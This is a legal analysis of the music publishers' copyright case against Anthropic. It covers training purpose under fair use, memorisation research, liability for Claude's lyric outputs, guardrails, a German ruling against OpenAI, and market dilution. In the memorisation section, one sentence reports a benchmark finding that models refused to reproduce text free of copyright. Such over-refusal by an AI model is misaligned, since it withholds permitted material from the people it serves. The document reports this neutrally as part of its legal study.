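Anthropic and the publishers agree that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics, but Anthropic describes the purpose more broadly. It says it copied a large and varied body of text to build a general-purpose model. The publishers say Anthropic copied lyrics so that Claude could supply existing lyrics and write new ones. Both may be true, since a company can gather text for a general purpose and still want part of it for a specific one.

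Which description of the purpose the court accepts could decide the first fair use factor. On Anthropic's description, the copying looks highly transformative, as it did to the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because a general language model has little in common with a lyric sheet. On the description given by Concord Music Group and the other publishers, Claude does the same job as a licensed lyric site or a songwriter. They give the example of an advertiser who gets the words of a jingle from Claude instead of paying a writer.

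### Authority for each description

The publishers rely on a passage in *Warhol* that requires courts to analyse the specific use alleged to infringe. They conclude that Judge Lee must consider what Anthropic did with their lyrics and leave aside the rest of its training. This is a fair reading, and it stops Anthropic from defending the copying of a song by pointing to what Claude learned from chemistry papers. But *Warhol*, which concerned one photograph and one magazine licence, does not settle how broadly to describe the purpose of a use. Training on a lyric is a specific use, and its purpose could still be to teach a model how language works.

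The exception in *Warhol* for copying with some other justification may help the publishers more, because it depends partly on whether the copying was reasonably necessary to achieve a new purpose. The Court also warned that most copying has some further purpose, in that it turns out to be socially useful. If Anthropic could have taught Claude language equally well without songs, its general aim is a weak justification for copying them. The first factor therefore depends partly on how much lyrics contribute to the model.

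The publishers' reading of *Warhol* also causes them some difficulty. They answer Anthropic's stated aim of teaching a model language by quoting the Court's statement that the inquiry is objective and cannot depend merely on the copier's intent. Yet they rely on Anthropic's internal records to show what it was trying to do. They can reply that the records show how Anthropic actually used the lyrics, which is convincing for a record of a training step but less so for a remark about what customers might want.

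Anthropic's closest authority is *Bartz*. Judge Alsup assessed each of the company's acts separately, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* notes, but he did not divide the training further by author or kind of book.

In a January 2024 brief, Anthropic also cited older decisions on search engines, book scanning and plagiarism detection. In one, a federal appeals court held in 2009 that a company could archive students' essays to check later essays for copying. These courts described the purpose by what the whole system did, which favours Anthropic. But the systems would probably pass the publishers' narrower test too, because each work serves the purpose individually. A search engine cannot find a book it has not indexed, and a plagiarism checker cannot match an essay it does not hold, whereas Claude could do without almost any single song. Anthropic depends mostly on *Bartz*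 and *Kadrey* for the idea that a work's place in a large pool can justify copying it, and neither decision binds Judge Lee.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation compares Claude with Sony's home video recorder, another general-purpose tool. The comparison is weak on this point because Sony's customers made the recordings at issue in that case, while Anthropic made the training copies itself. A product's many lawful uses do not automatically excuse its maker's own copying.

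In its 2024 brief, Anthropic argued that it used the lyrics for a new purpose, which is the argument that matters under *Warhol*. It also argued that training "literally" transforms lyrics by breaking them into tokens, but this adds little, since any computer converts text into another form to store or send it.

### Why the training data included lyrics

Lyrics can enter a model's training at two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of general text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers, to make it a useful assistant. Anthropic's explanation mainly concerns pretraining, while some of the publishers' most specific evidence concerns fine-tuning.

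Anthropic said in 2024 that lyrics were a "minuscule fraction" of the training data and that it did not seek them out or deliberately give them more weight than other web text. In its September 2026 reply, as summarised by MLex, it argued that any individual piece of data has only a marginal effect and that "what matters is having a large and diverse set of materials".

The argument from diversity helps the publishers more than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic said in its 2024 brief that a model cannot respond sensibly about rap music, cheesecake recipes or physics equations without having seen examples of each. This is a reason to include lyrics, but it also implies that lyrics make Claude better at dealing with songs. Even if lyrics were only a by-product of collecting web text, they could still have been useful for the purpose the publishers describe.

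In the publishers' second lawsuit, Universal Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic also obtained lyrics from songbooks and sheet music collections among the pirated books it downloaded. If so, some lyrics did not come from web pages, though Anthropic could still have acquired them incidentally in a bulk download. The complaint itself calls Claude a series of "general-purpose" models. Its allegations support claims that the court has dismissed for now, and they are not evidence in the first case.

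The publishers' most concrete public evidence is a set of fine-tuning prompts they quoted in a February 2024 filing. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic trained its AI to rip off copyrighted lyrics, music publishers allege*, one prompt read, "What are the lyrics to American Pie by Don McLean?" Others asked for the first verse of "I Am the Walrus" and for the name of a song containing certain words. The publishers said Anthropic had also "coached" Claude to help with adaptations, such as turning "All Along the Watchtower" into a short story or rewriting a song in Eminem's style.

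These prompts are evidence that Anthropic expected some people to ask for lyrics. In its brief a month earlier, the company had said that typical users do not request existing lyrics and have no reason to, because free websites provide them. The training examples show that at least some people did ask, although they may have been contractors, since Anthropic says crowd workers supplied part of its training data.

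The prompts are weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted Claude to do. A training example that contains a request for "American Pie" teaches the model to supply the lyric if the response is the full text, and to withhold it if the response is a refusal. A few dozen such examples among hundreds of thousands would suggest routine coverage of common requests, while a large dedicated set would suggest that Anthropic wanted a lyrics feature. The request to identify a song resembles a search, which courts have treated more favourably than supplying the text.

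The publishers say in their March 2026 motion that Anthropic's records "leave no doubt" about its purpose. They cite the records through Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Moving Separate Statement in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the statement of facts filed with the redacted motion. Anthropic's 2024 brief is also redacted on two relevant points, the number of tokens used to train Claude 2 and the cost of removing the publishers' lyrics from training data. Judge Lee can see the sealed material, so she may be able to judge the purpose more confidently than an outsider can.

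### How much one text contributes

Researchers measure the contribution of training data most directly by training a model twice, once with the data and once without it. If P(D) is the model's score on a test after training on all the data D, the contribution of a subset S is:

P(D) − P(D without S)

The result depends on the test. Lyrics might add nothing to a model's arithmetic score but a good deal to its songwriting score. The result also depends on how much text the researchers remove. Leaving out one love song will hardly matter if thousands of others remain, while leaving out all of them might make the model noticeably worse at writing one. Lyrics as a category can therefore contribute more than the sum of what individual songs contribute.

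If a typical lyric had 400 tokens and the whole collection had two trillion, the 499 works in suit would make up about one ten-millionth of the collection. A million lyrics would make up one five-thousandth, which is still small but might be enough to affect particular skills.

Training a large model again for every such question would be too expensive, so researchers also estimate influence from a model they have already trained. A standard formula for the influence of a training text z on a test passage q is:

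influence(z, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's prediction error, and ∇L is how that error changes when the model's internal numbers change slightly. H describes how sharply the overall training error rises as those numbers move away from their trained values. A high score means that giving z slightly more weight in training would make the model better at predicting q. The formula approximates the effect of small changes, so it is better suited to removing one song than to removing every lyric.

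In 2023, Roger Grosse, Jared Kaplan and other Anthropic researchers applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence on typical answers was spread over many training texts. This supports Anthropic's claim about individual works, but it does not show that a whole category of works is unimportant. A memorised song is also a different case, because a single text may account for most of an answer.

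Research from 2025 complicates the publishers' claim that lyrics are useful only for generating lyrics. Tyler Chang and colleagues traced a language model's factual answers to its training text and found that the most influential passages often did not state the relevant fact. Text can evidently help a model in ways its subject does not suggest. Songs might therefore improve Claude's grasp of idiom or emotion in other writing, but Anthropic would need evidence that they do.

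Other experiments from that year suggest that developers can leave out a good deal of copyrighted text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues trained two models only on public domain and openly licensed text, and these performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size. The models are modest by today's standards, so the result does not show that a company could build a current version of Claude this way. Javier de la Rosa and colleagues trained Norwegian models with and without various copyrighted collections. Books and newspapers tended to improve performance overall, but fiction seemed to worsen it. This is a reason not to assume that all expressive writing helps, although fiction differs from lyrics and the result depends on the tasks they tested.

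The 2026 studies cited by the Association of American Publishers and its co-signers measure whether models can repeat books, but a model may be able to repeat a text that adds little to its other abilities. Neither these studies nor the 2025 experiments isolate the effect of song lyrics on a model like Claude.

### If lyrics matter so little, why keep them?

In 2024 Anthropic responded to the suggestion that it stop training on the publishers' lyrics largely by arguing that this would be burdensome. It said the proposed injunction would cover a constantly changing catalogue, and that the publishers had pointed it to a public list of song titles without the lyrics. Filtering out a few lyric websites would be easy, but finding every verse quoted in a review, novel or forum post would be much harder.

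This explains why Anthropic might not remove every line, but not why it could not remove most of them. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for smaller models. The models knew less about that subject but were not noticeably worse at others, and the filtering took under one per cent of the computing used for training. Anthropic also says its guardrails can stop Claude from giving out lyrics. If Anthropic can recognise lyrics in Claude's answers, it can probably recognise many of them in training text.

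Anthropic's better answer is Alsup's view that copying can be reasonable even if the company had alternatives. But if Judge Lee asks what justified copying lyrics in particular, Anthropic can't easily say they contributed nothing, because then it had little need to copy them. Saying they mainly helped Claude write songs would support the publishers' description. Anthropic's best position is that lyrics improved Claude's language more generally, although the publishers say the company has no evidence of this.

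Claude can help with songs without replacing them. It might use what it learned from lyrics to explain a verse to someone learning English, discuss a rhyme scheme or help a comedian write a parody. The publishers leave such uses out of their description, just as Anthropic plays down requests for existing lyrics in its own.

### Could training on any work be transformative?

The publishers' test also has a problem, because models tend to learn most about a kind of writing from examples of it. A narrow description of the purpose will therefore usually make training look like an attempt to reproduce its source. For example, a company would be training on cookery books to write recipes and on news reports to write news. Under this test, training might still count as transformative if it produced a spam filter or a search tool, but rarely if it produced a model that writes. That would go well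 beyond *Warhol*, in which the Court treated differences in purpose as a matter of degree.

Anthropic's test, in turn, could be too generous. Suppose a company deliberately added a complete lyrics database to a trillion tokens of other text so that it could offer a lyrics service. If courts considered only the overall purpose of training, they would overlook the reason for adding the database because it was such a small part of the collection. Anthropic denies having selected lyrics in this way, but a legal test should distinguish companies that do from those that don't.

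Judge Lee could avoid both extremes by asking whether Anthropic treated lyrics differently from other text. Collecting them along with the rest of the web would support describing the purpose as training in general. Seeking out lyric databases, giving lyrics extra weight or fine-tuning Claude to recite songs would support the narrower description. She could also find a general purpose in pretraining and a lyric-specific one in some of the fine-tuning.

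The stages may be hard to separate, however. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by Xinyue Liu and colleagues that the Association of American Publishers cites, reports that fine-tuning can activate a model's verbatim recall of copyrighted books. If the same is true of songs, lyrics that Anthropic copied for a general purpose could later be used for a feature that supplies them. The publishers would then have a stronger argument for treating both stages as one use, provided they could show that Anthropic intended its fine-tuning to have that effect.

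## The lyrics Claude reproduced and who is responsible for them

The publishers' investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to each of the 499 works in the lawsuit. In their March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers say Claude supplied all 499 word for word or nearly so, and often named the song as well. Anthropic replies that the person who types a request makes the resulting copy, and that in many of the publishers' examples that person was the publishers' own agent.

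### What the tests found

At least some of the tests date from 2023. BMG, which is suing Anthropic separately, gave six examples of Claude's output in its complaint. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic says all six come from a 2023 declaration by the publishers' investigator. Anthropic's main public model at the time was Claude 2, which could not search the web, so any lyrics it gave came from its training unless the user had pasted them in.

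The publishers' early examples ranged from a direct request for the lyrics of Katy Perry's "Roar" to a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, which Claude answered using lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". In their motion, they count dozens of indirect prompts like the second. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor they hired as an expert, compared Claude's answers with the lyrics and found substantial word-for-word overlap.

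A plaintiff has to show that the defendant copied the work and did not arrive at the same words independently. Two writers working independently will not write the same forty lines in the same order, so an expert is hardly needed to show copying in Claude's responses to direct requests for lyrics. Leonard's comparison matters more where Claude mixed existing lines with other text. Any count of matching words needs care with songs, though, because a chorus that appears three times is counted three times, and a model that has written it once can copy the repeats from its own answer.

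The publishers also cite Anthropic's records of what Claude told its users. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers say Claude gave lyrics to people who wanted translations, chords, homework help or articles designed to rank well in search engines. Many of these people had not asked for lyrics, and some had asked for a new song.

These records came out of a long dispute over evidence. According to the *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), Anthropic handed over about 15,000 prompts with Claude's answers, which it found by searching for keywords near the titles or lyrics of the works in suit. The publishers also planned to use statistics from a random sample of 5 million prompts and answers.

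The keyword search was bound to turn up lyrics, so the random sample is a much better guide to how common they are. If a random sample of *n* answers contained no reproduced lyrics, one could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3/*n*, which for 5 million answers is roughly one in 1.7 million. One copy of one song is enough for infringement, whatever the rate. But the rate bears on market harm, and a low one would support Anthropic's view that hardly anyone uses Claude to look up lyrics.

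### How a model comes to store a song

Training on a sentence once changes a model's internal numbers very slightly, and later training may undo the change. But when the same chorus appears hundreds of times in the training data, the changes add up until each word almost determines the next.

Researchers call this memorisation, and they can measure it by giving a model an opening *p* and calculating the probability that it continues with a particular passage of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

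P(passage | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of reproducing a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long passages are hard to reproduce. To reproduce 50 particular tokens more than half the time, a model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6 per cent. A model that has learned only the general patterns of love songs will fall far short of that.

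Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that language models generated a sequence appearing ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one appearing once. Hit songs are especially likely to be reproduced for this reason, because dozens of lyric sites carry the same words. Tools that remove duplicates by comparing whole pages can miss these copies, since two sites may surround the same lyric with different menus and comments.

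In a study published in 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of texts from their training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to reproduce a text when the training data contained more copies of it or when they were given a longer opening. One model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1 per cent of The Pile, the text collection that the publishers name as a source of Anthropic's lyrics.

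No model can memorise everything in its training data. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. If a lyric has 400 tokens and each token needs about 4 bits, all 499 songs would fit into about 220,000 parameters, a negligible part of a model with billions. At the same rate, a training collection of two trillion tokens would need over twenty times the capacity of a model with 100 billion parameters. Such a model therefore has to learn general patterns from most of its text, but it has ample room to store some famous songs whole.

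A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, but that most of the models they tested had not memorised most books. Given this and Ahmed and colleagues' findings on commercial models, the publishers' results for famous songs are unsurprising.

There is less research on lyrics. *SHIELD*, a 2024 benchmark by Xiaoze Liu and colleagues, includes lyrics from heavily streamed songs alongside books and poems. They found that models could reproduce copyrighted text and also refuse to reproduce text that was free of copyright.

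How many times the investigators asked also matters, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of reciting a song on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. Lyrics reproduced only on the hundredth attempt are still a copy, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer would receive.

Anthropic's staff knew about memorisation before the lawsuit. Music Business Worldwide reports that the publishers quote an internal memo from August 2023, two months before they sued, which said that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". They also quote co-founder Benjamin Mann's testimony that certain content is "worth memorizing". Without context, it is unclear whether Mann meant lyrics, since a company might want its model to memorise physical constants or the text of a constitution but not pop songs.

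The publishers' evidence about fine-tuning is more specific. They say that Anthropic's human reviewers, in a dataset the company has made public, "chose" answers with accurate lyrics and rejected answers with inaccurate ones. In this kind of fine-tuning, people compare two answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. A preference for accurate lyrics would therefore train a model to recite them. A list of prompts alone could not establish that. The publishers would still have to connect this dataset to the versions of Claude their investigators tested.

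### Copies made for an investigator

Anthropic's objection to the investigators rests on the principle that a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright, and neither can someone acting with its permission. If the investigators made the copies, and did so for the publishers, those copies were not infringing.

The publishers answer that a defendant who supplies a copy to a plaintiff's agent is still liable. In Concord Music Group's motion, they cite a 2018 ruling about a streaming device, in which the court accepted an investigator's repeated access to films as evidence that customers had the same access. They also cite a 2015 ruling in which the plaintiffs' agents themselves performed and displayed the works at the defendants' premises. Both rulings come from trial courts in Los Angeles and do not bind Judge Lee.

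An appeals decision from another region, *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), also helps the publishers. A portrait studio sent an investigator to a photo shop with copyrighted pictures, and the shop copied them. The Eighth Circuit held that these copies infringed, because the studio had hired the investigator to detect infringement and had not given the shop permission. This is sensible, because otherwise an owner who tested whether a business was copying its work could hardly use the result as evidence.

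But in *Olan Mills* the shop's employees clearly made the copies. Anthropic's objection therefore depends on its other argument, that the user makes the copies in Claude's answers. If that is right, the publishers lose every example in which the user was their agent. But if Anthropic makes the copies, it helps Anthropic little that an investigator asked for them.

This could greatly change the number of songs at issue, and statutory damages depend on the number of works. The investigators obtained all 499, but Claude may have given ordinary users only some of them. Without the investigators' copies, the publishers would have to find an unauthorised copy of each song in Anthropic's records.

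### Who makes the copy

US courts do not hold a company directly liable merely because someone used its equipment to copy. A judge in San Jose stated this rule in 1995, in a case about an internet provider whose system had carried a customer's posts of Scientology texts. He required "some element of volition or causation" by the provider. Lawyers now call this requirement volitional conduct, a slightly misleading name because the rule is not about intention. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit explained that the defendant's conduct must be the direct cause of the infringement.

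The best precedent for Anthropic is *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network*, from the same appeals court. Dish gave its customers a recorder that could save a whole evening's programmes from four networks once they switched the feature on. Although Dish decided how long the recordings stayed available and controlled much else about the system, the Ninth Circuit held in 2013 that the customers probably made the copies, because the system recorded only at their command. Anthropic can argue that Claude also produces nothing until a person types something. The publishers' motion cites the trial judge's decision in *Dish* on another subject but doesn't mention the appeal.

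The publishers rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision about house photographs on a property website. The court did not hold Zillow directly liable for photographs that estate agents and others had supplied for its listings. Zillow remained liable for several thousand photographs that its own staff had selected and tagged for a searchable section about home design. The publishers quote the court's test, which is whether a company selected the material or instigated the copying. They say Anthropic did both when it chose its training datasets and put them on its servers.

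Anthropic can object that it selected training text in bulk and never picked out a lyric for a particular user. But Zillow received its listing photographs from people who had assured it that they held the rights, while Anthropic collected at least some of the lyrics with its own web crawlers, without any such assurance.

In a 2014 dissent in a case about a television service called Aereo, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a copy shop, whose customers bring in the documents, from a video-on-demand service. Both respond automatically to customers, but video services "choose the content". Claude is more like the video service than the copy shop. A user who types the name of a song supplies three or four words and receives three hundred, generated by a model that Anthropic built and trained on text it had chosen to copy.

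The comparison is imperfect because a video service knows which films it offers, whereas Anthropic has no catalogue of the passages Claude has memorised and cannot predict exactly what Claude will write. Anthropic is still far better placed than any user to find out.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on what the user requested. A user who pastes in half a song and asks Claude to finish it with the original words has done much to cause the copy. The argument is weaker when a user simply asks for the lyrics, because the user wants the copy but contributes none of the text. It is weakest when someone asks for a new song and receives an old one. In Concord Music Group's motion, the publishers say the argument would penalise users "for infringements they never requested and could not control". Infringement does not require knowledge, so those users could in principle be liable for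 a chorus they believed was new.

The publishers also rely too heavily on a 2021 trial ruling about Redbubble, a website that prints customers' designs on merchandise. They quote the judge's view that automatic steps are volitional when a company designed its software to perform them for its own profit. But Dish also designed its recorder to copy television programmes for profit, and it won, so the Redbubble ruling cannot be a general rule for judges bound by the Ninth Circuit.

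On balance, the publishers have the better argument for lyrics that users did not request, and probably for lyrics they requested directly, because Anthropic selected and copied the text and its training put the words into the model. But *Dish* is a serious obstacle to summary judgment on direct requests, and the precedents concern machines that stored or passed on files, not a program that composes an answer word by word.

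### The withdrawn claims and *Cox*

Until April 2026, the publishers also claimed that Anthropic was liable for contributing to users' infringement and profiting from it, so Anthropic might still have been liable if Judge Lee decided that users made the copies. The publishers dropped these claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). "With prejudice" means that they cannot bring the claims again. They told Anthropic on 19 April that they intended to drop them and filed the notice the next day, when Anthropic had not agreed to let them remove the claims from the complaint.

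The argument that "the user made the copy" has therefore become a complete defence to the output claim in this case. If Anthropic won on it now, the publishers would be left with only the training claim and the claim about copyright notices, whereas before the withdrawal they could still have argued that Anthropic was responsible for its users.

The argument is also somewhat awkward for Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Says IP Suit Doesn't Show AI Users Infringed Lyrics* describes an earlier motion in which the company asked the court to dismiss most of the case, arguing that the publishers had not shown that users infringed. Anthropic now says that users are the direct infringers. The two positions can be consistent, because the company may mean that any infringer would be a user and that the publishers have identified few infringers besides their own agents. Under this argument, Claude could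 give a customer a complete lyric and the publishers could hold only the customer responsible.

The publishers did not say why they withdrew the claims, but the timing suggests that they were responding to *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Supreme Court decided that case in late March 2026, days after the publishers filed their motion. Record companies and music publishers had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

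Knowledge alone is therefore no longer enough, and the publishers' contributory claim had depended heavily on it. Judge Lee let the claim proceed in October 2025 because, if the publishers' allegations were true, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement by Claude users", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. After *Cox*, the publishers would have had to show that Anthropic encouraged people to obtain lyrics illegally or that Claude was tailored to that use. The second would have been very hard to prove because Claude has so many lawful uses.

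*Cox* is a weaker explanation for the other withdrawn claim, vicarious infringement, because the Supreme Court did not rule on that issue. Vicarious infringement concerns profit and control. An appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox in 2024, reasoning that a flat monthly fee gave the company no direct profit from its customers' infringement. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about Claude subscriptions. The music business site AI Musicpreneur attributes the withdrawal to *Cox*, which is plausible but the site's own inference. It also reports that the publishers dropped a vicarious claim from their second suit, without prejudice, a month later.

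The publishers may also have had a tactical reason to drop the secondary claims. To prove either one, they would have had to argue that Claude's users infringed, while also arguing that Anthropic, not its users, makes the copies. A party can argue in the alternative, but dropping these claims made their case simpler.

### Guardrails before and after the lawsuit

The two sides disagree about when Anthropic began to block lyrics. Anthropic says it has long had guardrails against reproducing them. The publishers say it added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' summary of their motion. Both accounts could be partly right if Claude's early training discouraged copying in general and Anthropic added measures aimed at lyrics later. The 2023 tests suggest that any guardrails Anthropic had then did not work well for songs.

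To block lyrics, a developer can train the model to decline requests for them, add standing instructions that the user does not see, or compare each answer with a database of lyrics and stop the ones that match. The comparison catches long exact copies reliably, but it may miss a translation or a verse with every third word changed. A stricter comparison starts to block short quotations in reviews and lessons.

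The dispute over Claude's output became less urgent on 30 December 2024, when Anthropic signed an agreement that the law firm Pillsbury describes as a partial injunction. The court approved it in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers reported that the guardrails were failing, the company had to investigate and reply in writing, saying how it would fix the problem or that it would not. It admitted no liability. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, the agreement is why Judge Lee considered only training when she refused an injunction in March 2025.

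The guardrails have not stopped all copying. Music Business Worldwide reports that the publishers list songs whose lyrics Claude reproduced after the lawsuit began, including "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". The date of each answer matters, because an answer from the weeks after the publishers sued in October 2023 doesn't show how well the guardrails worked in 2025.

The newer lawsuits suggest that it has become harder to get Claude to reproduce lyrics. Anthropic says the complaint in the publishers' second suit contains no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works involved, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). The publishers maintain that Claude "has generated and continues to generate" their lyrics, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal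 in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Anthropic also argues that BMG itself describes the later guardrails as stronger, PayAuthors reports. Anthropic has moved to limit BMG's output claim to models released before the publishers first sued, and Judge Lee is due to hear the motion on 24 February 2027.

A plaintiff with thousands of songs and easy access to Claude has every reason to include a recent example if it can get one, so the absence of recent ones is fairly good evidence for Anthropic. This evidence helps the company most on what Claude does now, since better guardrails do not undo copies that Claude made in 2023.

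Guardrails could also hurt Anthropic on the question of who makes the copies, because they show that the company can control which words reach a user. Control is part of the Ninth Circuit's test in *Zillow*. But it would be perverse if a company increased its liability by trying to prevent infringement. A judge could avoid that result by relying on how Anthropic chose its training text and treating the guardrails as relevant mainly to fair use and damages.

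The publishers emphasize two statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an April 2024 interview, he said everyone agrees that models "shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". According to Concord Music Group's motion, he later testified that they shouldn't do so because "it's against the law". These statements make it hard for Anthropic to defend complete lyrics in Claude's answers as fair use.

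The statements help the publishers less on other points. Amodei was talking about output, and he defended training as fair use in the same 2024 interview. His testimony also does not settle whether the company or the user breaks the law when a lyric appears, and a judge need not defer to a chief executive on a legal question. If the publishers prove that Anthropic infringed, the statements and the 2023 memo could support a finding of wilful infringement, which would raise the maximum statutory damages.

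### The Munich ruling against OpenAI

A German court has already decided several of these questions for song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had provided lyrics in response to simple questions, such as what a song's words were. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025.

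The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that a model stores only what it has learned from its training data as a whole, and no particular text. The judges replied that it does not matter if the words exist only as probabilities spread across many parameters, so long as the model can reliably produce them. They ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. The court also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them, did not cover storing the works in a model.

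OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible for the output, much as Anthropic does. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and trained them. It held that a short question did not shift responsibility for the answer to the user. This reasoning is close to the publishers' argument under *Zillow*, and the OpenAI case involved the same kind of text and prompt. The judgment was not final when the court delivered it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

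Judge Lee may find the Munich court's reasoning on responsibility persuasive, but she cannot adopt its result on that basis alone, because Germany has no general fair use defence. Once the Munich court had rejected the specific exceptions, OpenAI had little left to argue. In *Bartz*, by contrast, Judge Alsup assumed that Claude had memorised the authors' books and still held that the training was fair use. European judges also disagree. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

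The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive a work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A model that reliably reproduces a song's lyrics arguably fits this definition. If Judge Lee agreed, Anthropic would hold a copy of each memorised song for as long as it kept the model, even if guardrails stopped users from seeing the words. The company would then have to show that fair use covered that copy too. Its argument that users make the copies would not help, because the words would be in the model before anyone asked for them.

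## Whether AI-written lyrics harm the market for human songwriting

The publishers would object to the new lyrics Claude writes even if it never repeated another line of an existing song. They argue that synthetic lyrics compete with human songwriting in enormous numbers and so lower its value. This theory, called market dilution, falls under the fourth fair use factor. The publishers could win the training claim on it even if Judge Lee finds the training transformative.

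### How dilution is supposed to work

Judge Chhabria set out the theory of indirect substitution in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although he ruled for Meta because the authors had no evidence for it. He reasoned that people can use a model trained on copyrighted works to generate similar books or songs with "a tiny fraction of the time and creativity" that a human author needs. They put so many of these on the market that some buyers choose one instead of a human work. In his view, authors then earn less, and fewer people think it worthwhile to write. Chhabria counted this as a harm even if none of the new works copies an old one, because when a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of a human one, the human author still loses a sale.

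Concord Music Group and the other publishers quote his prediction that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". But he thought the effect would differ between works. Machine-written biographies of Lyndon Johnson would perhaps not hurt Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which is at the top of many readers' lists, but they would hurt lesser-known biographies.

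That distinction is awkward for the publishers because their examples are mostly famous songs. Someone who wants to hear "White Christmas" is unlikely to accept a new song about snow as a substitute.

The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view of dilution in May 2025, a month before Chhabria's ruling, in the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It conceded that the question was "uncharted territory", but said that the statute covers any effect on the potential market. It argued that the speed and scale of AI output threaten works of the same kind as those in the training data, because authors face more competition for sales and audiences have more trouble finding their work. The Office added that AI works can dilute royalty pools, citing comments from Universal. It issued the report as a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

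The royalty pool gives the publishers a better answer to the problem of famous songs. Services such as Spotify set aside a sum for music and divide it according to each song's share of all streams. If listeners stream more AI tracks, every other song's share falls. An AI track can therefore reduce the royalties from "White Christmas" even if nobody who likes that song ever hears the AI track. Book sales have no close equivalent, because a novelist loses money only when somebody buys a different book instead.

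### Competition and copying

Anthropic and its supporters reply that copyright protects authors against copying, not competition. Judge Alsup accepted this argument in the *Order on Fair Use* when he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. He cited *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to treat competition from rival games as the kind of market harm that defeats fair use.

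The comparison works because it separates two kinds of loss. If a school teaches creative writing with novels it photocopied without permission, the novelists can object to the lost sales. They could hardly claim a share of the earnings from novels its pupils later write, even though the copying may have helped them become novelists.

In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that a parody may destroy demand for the original by ridiculing it, just as a harsh review may close a play, and that copyright law offers no remedy for this. Copyright law therefore does not recognise some market harms, even when copying causes them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that dilution is one of these.

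*Campbell* does not settle the matter for Anthropic, however. A parody can destroy demand for a song without taking its customers, whereas AI-written lyrics serve the same demand as human ones. Judge Chhabria also rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model can write far more than any pupil.

Both sides can find support in the wording of the fourth factor, which refers to the market for, or value of, "the copyrighted work". Because "work" is singular, a narrow reading would require the publishers to show that Claude made particular songs less valuable. But "value" is a broad word, and a song that earns less from each stream has lost value in an ordinary sense. As Complete Music Update explains, Chhabria was also willing to consider harm to the whole category a work belongs to, which here would be lyrics in general.

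More precedent supports Alsup's view, because *Sega* and the later PlayStation decision both found copying to be fair use even though it led to rival products. The evidence on dilution matters only if Judge Lee prefers Chhabria's view. The publishers would then have to prove much that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* never tried to prove.

### Where the figure of 120,000 comes from

The publishers' most specific number is Matt Oppenheim's count of nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. EconoTimes reported the count without saying how he arrived at it.

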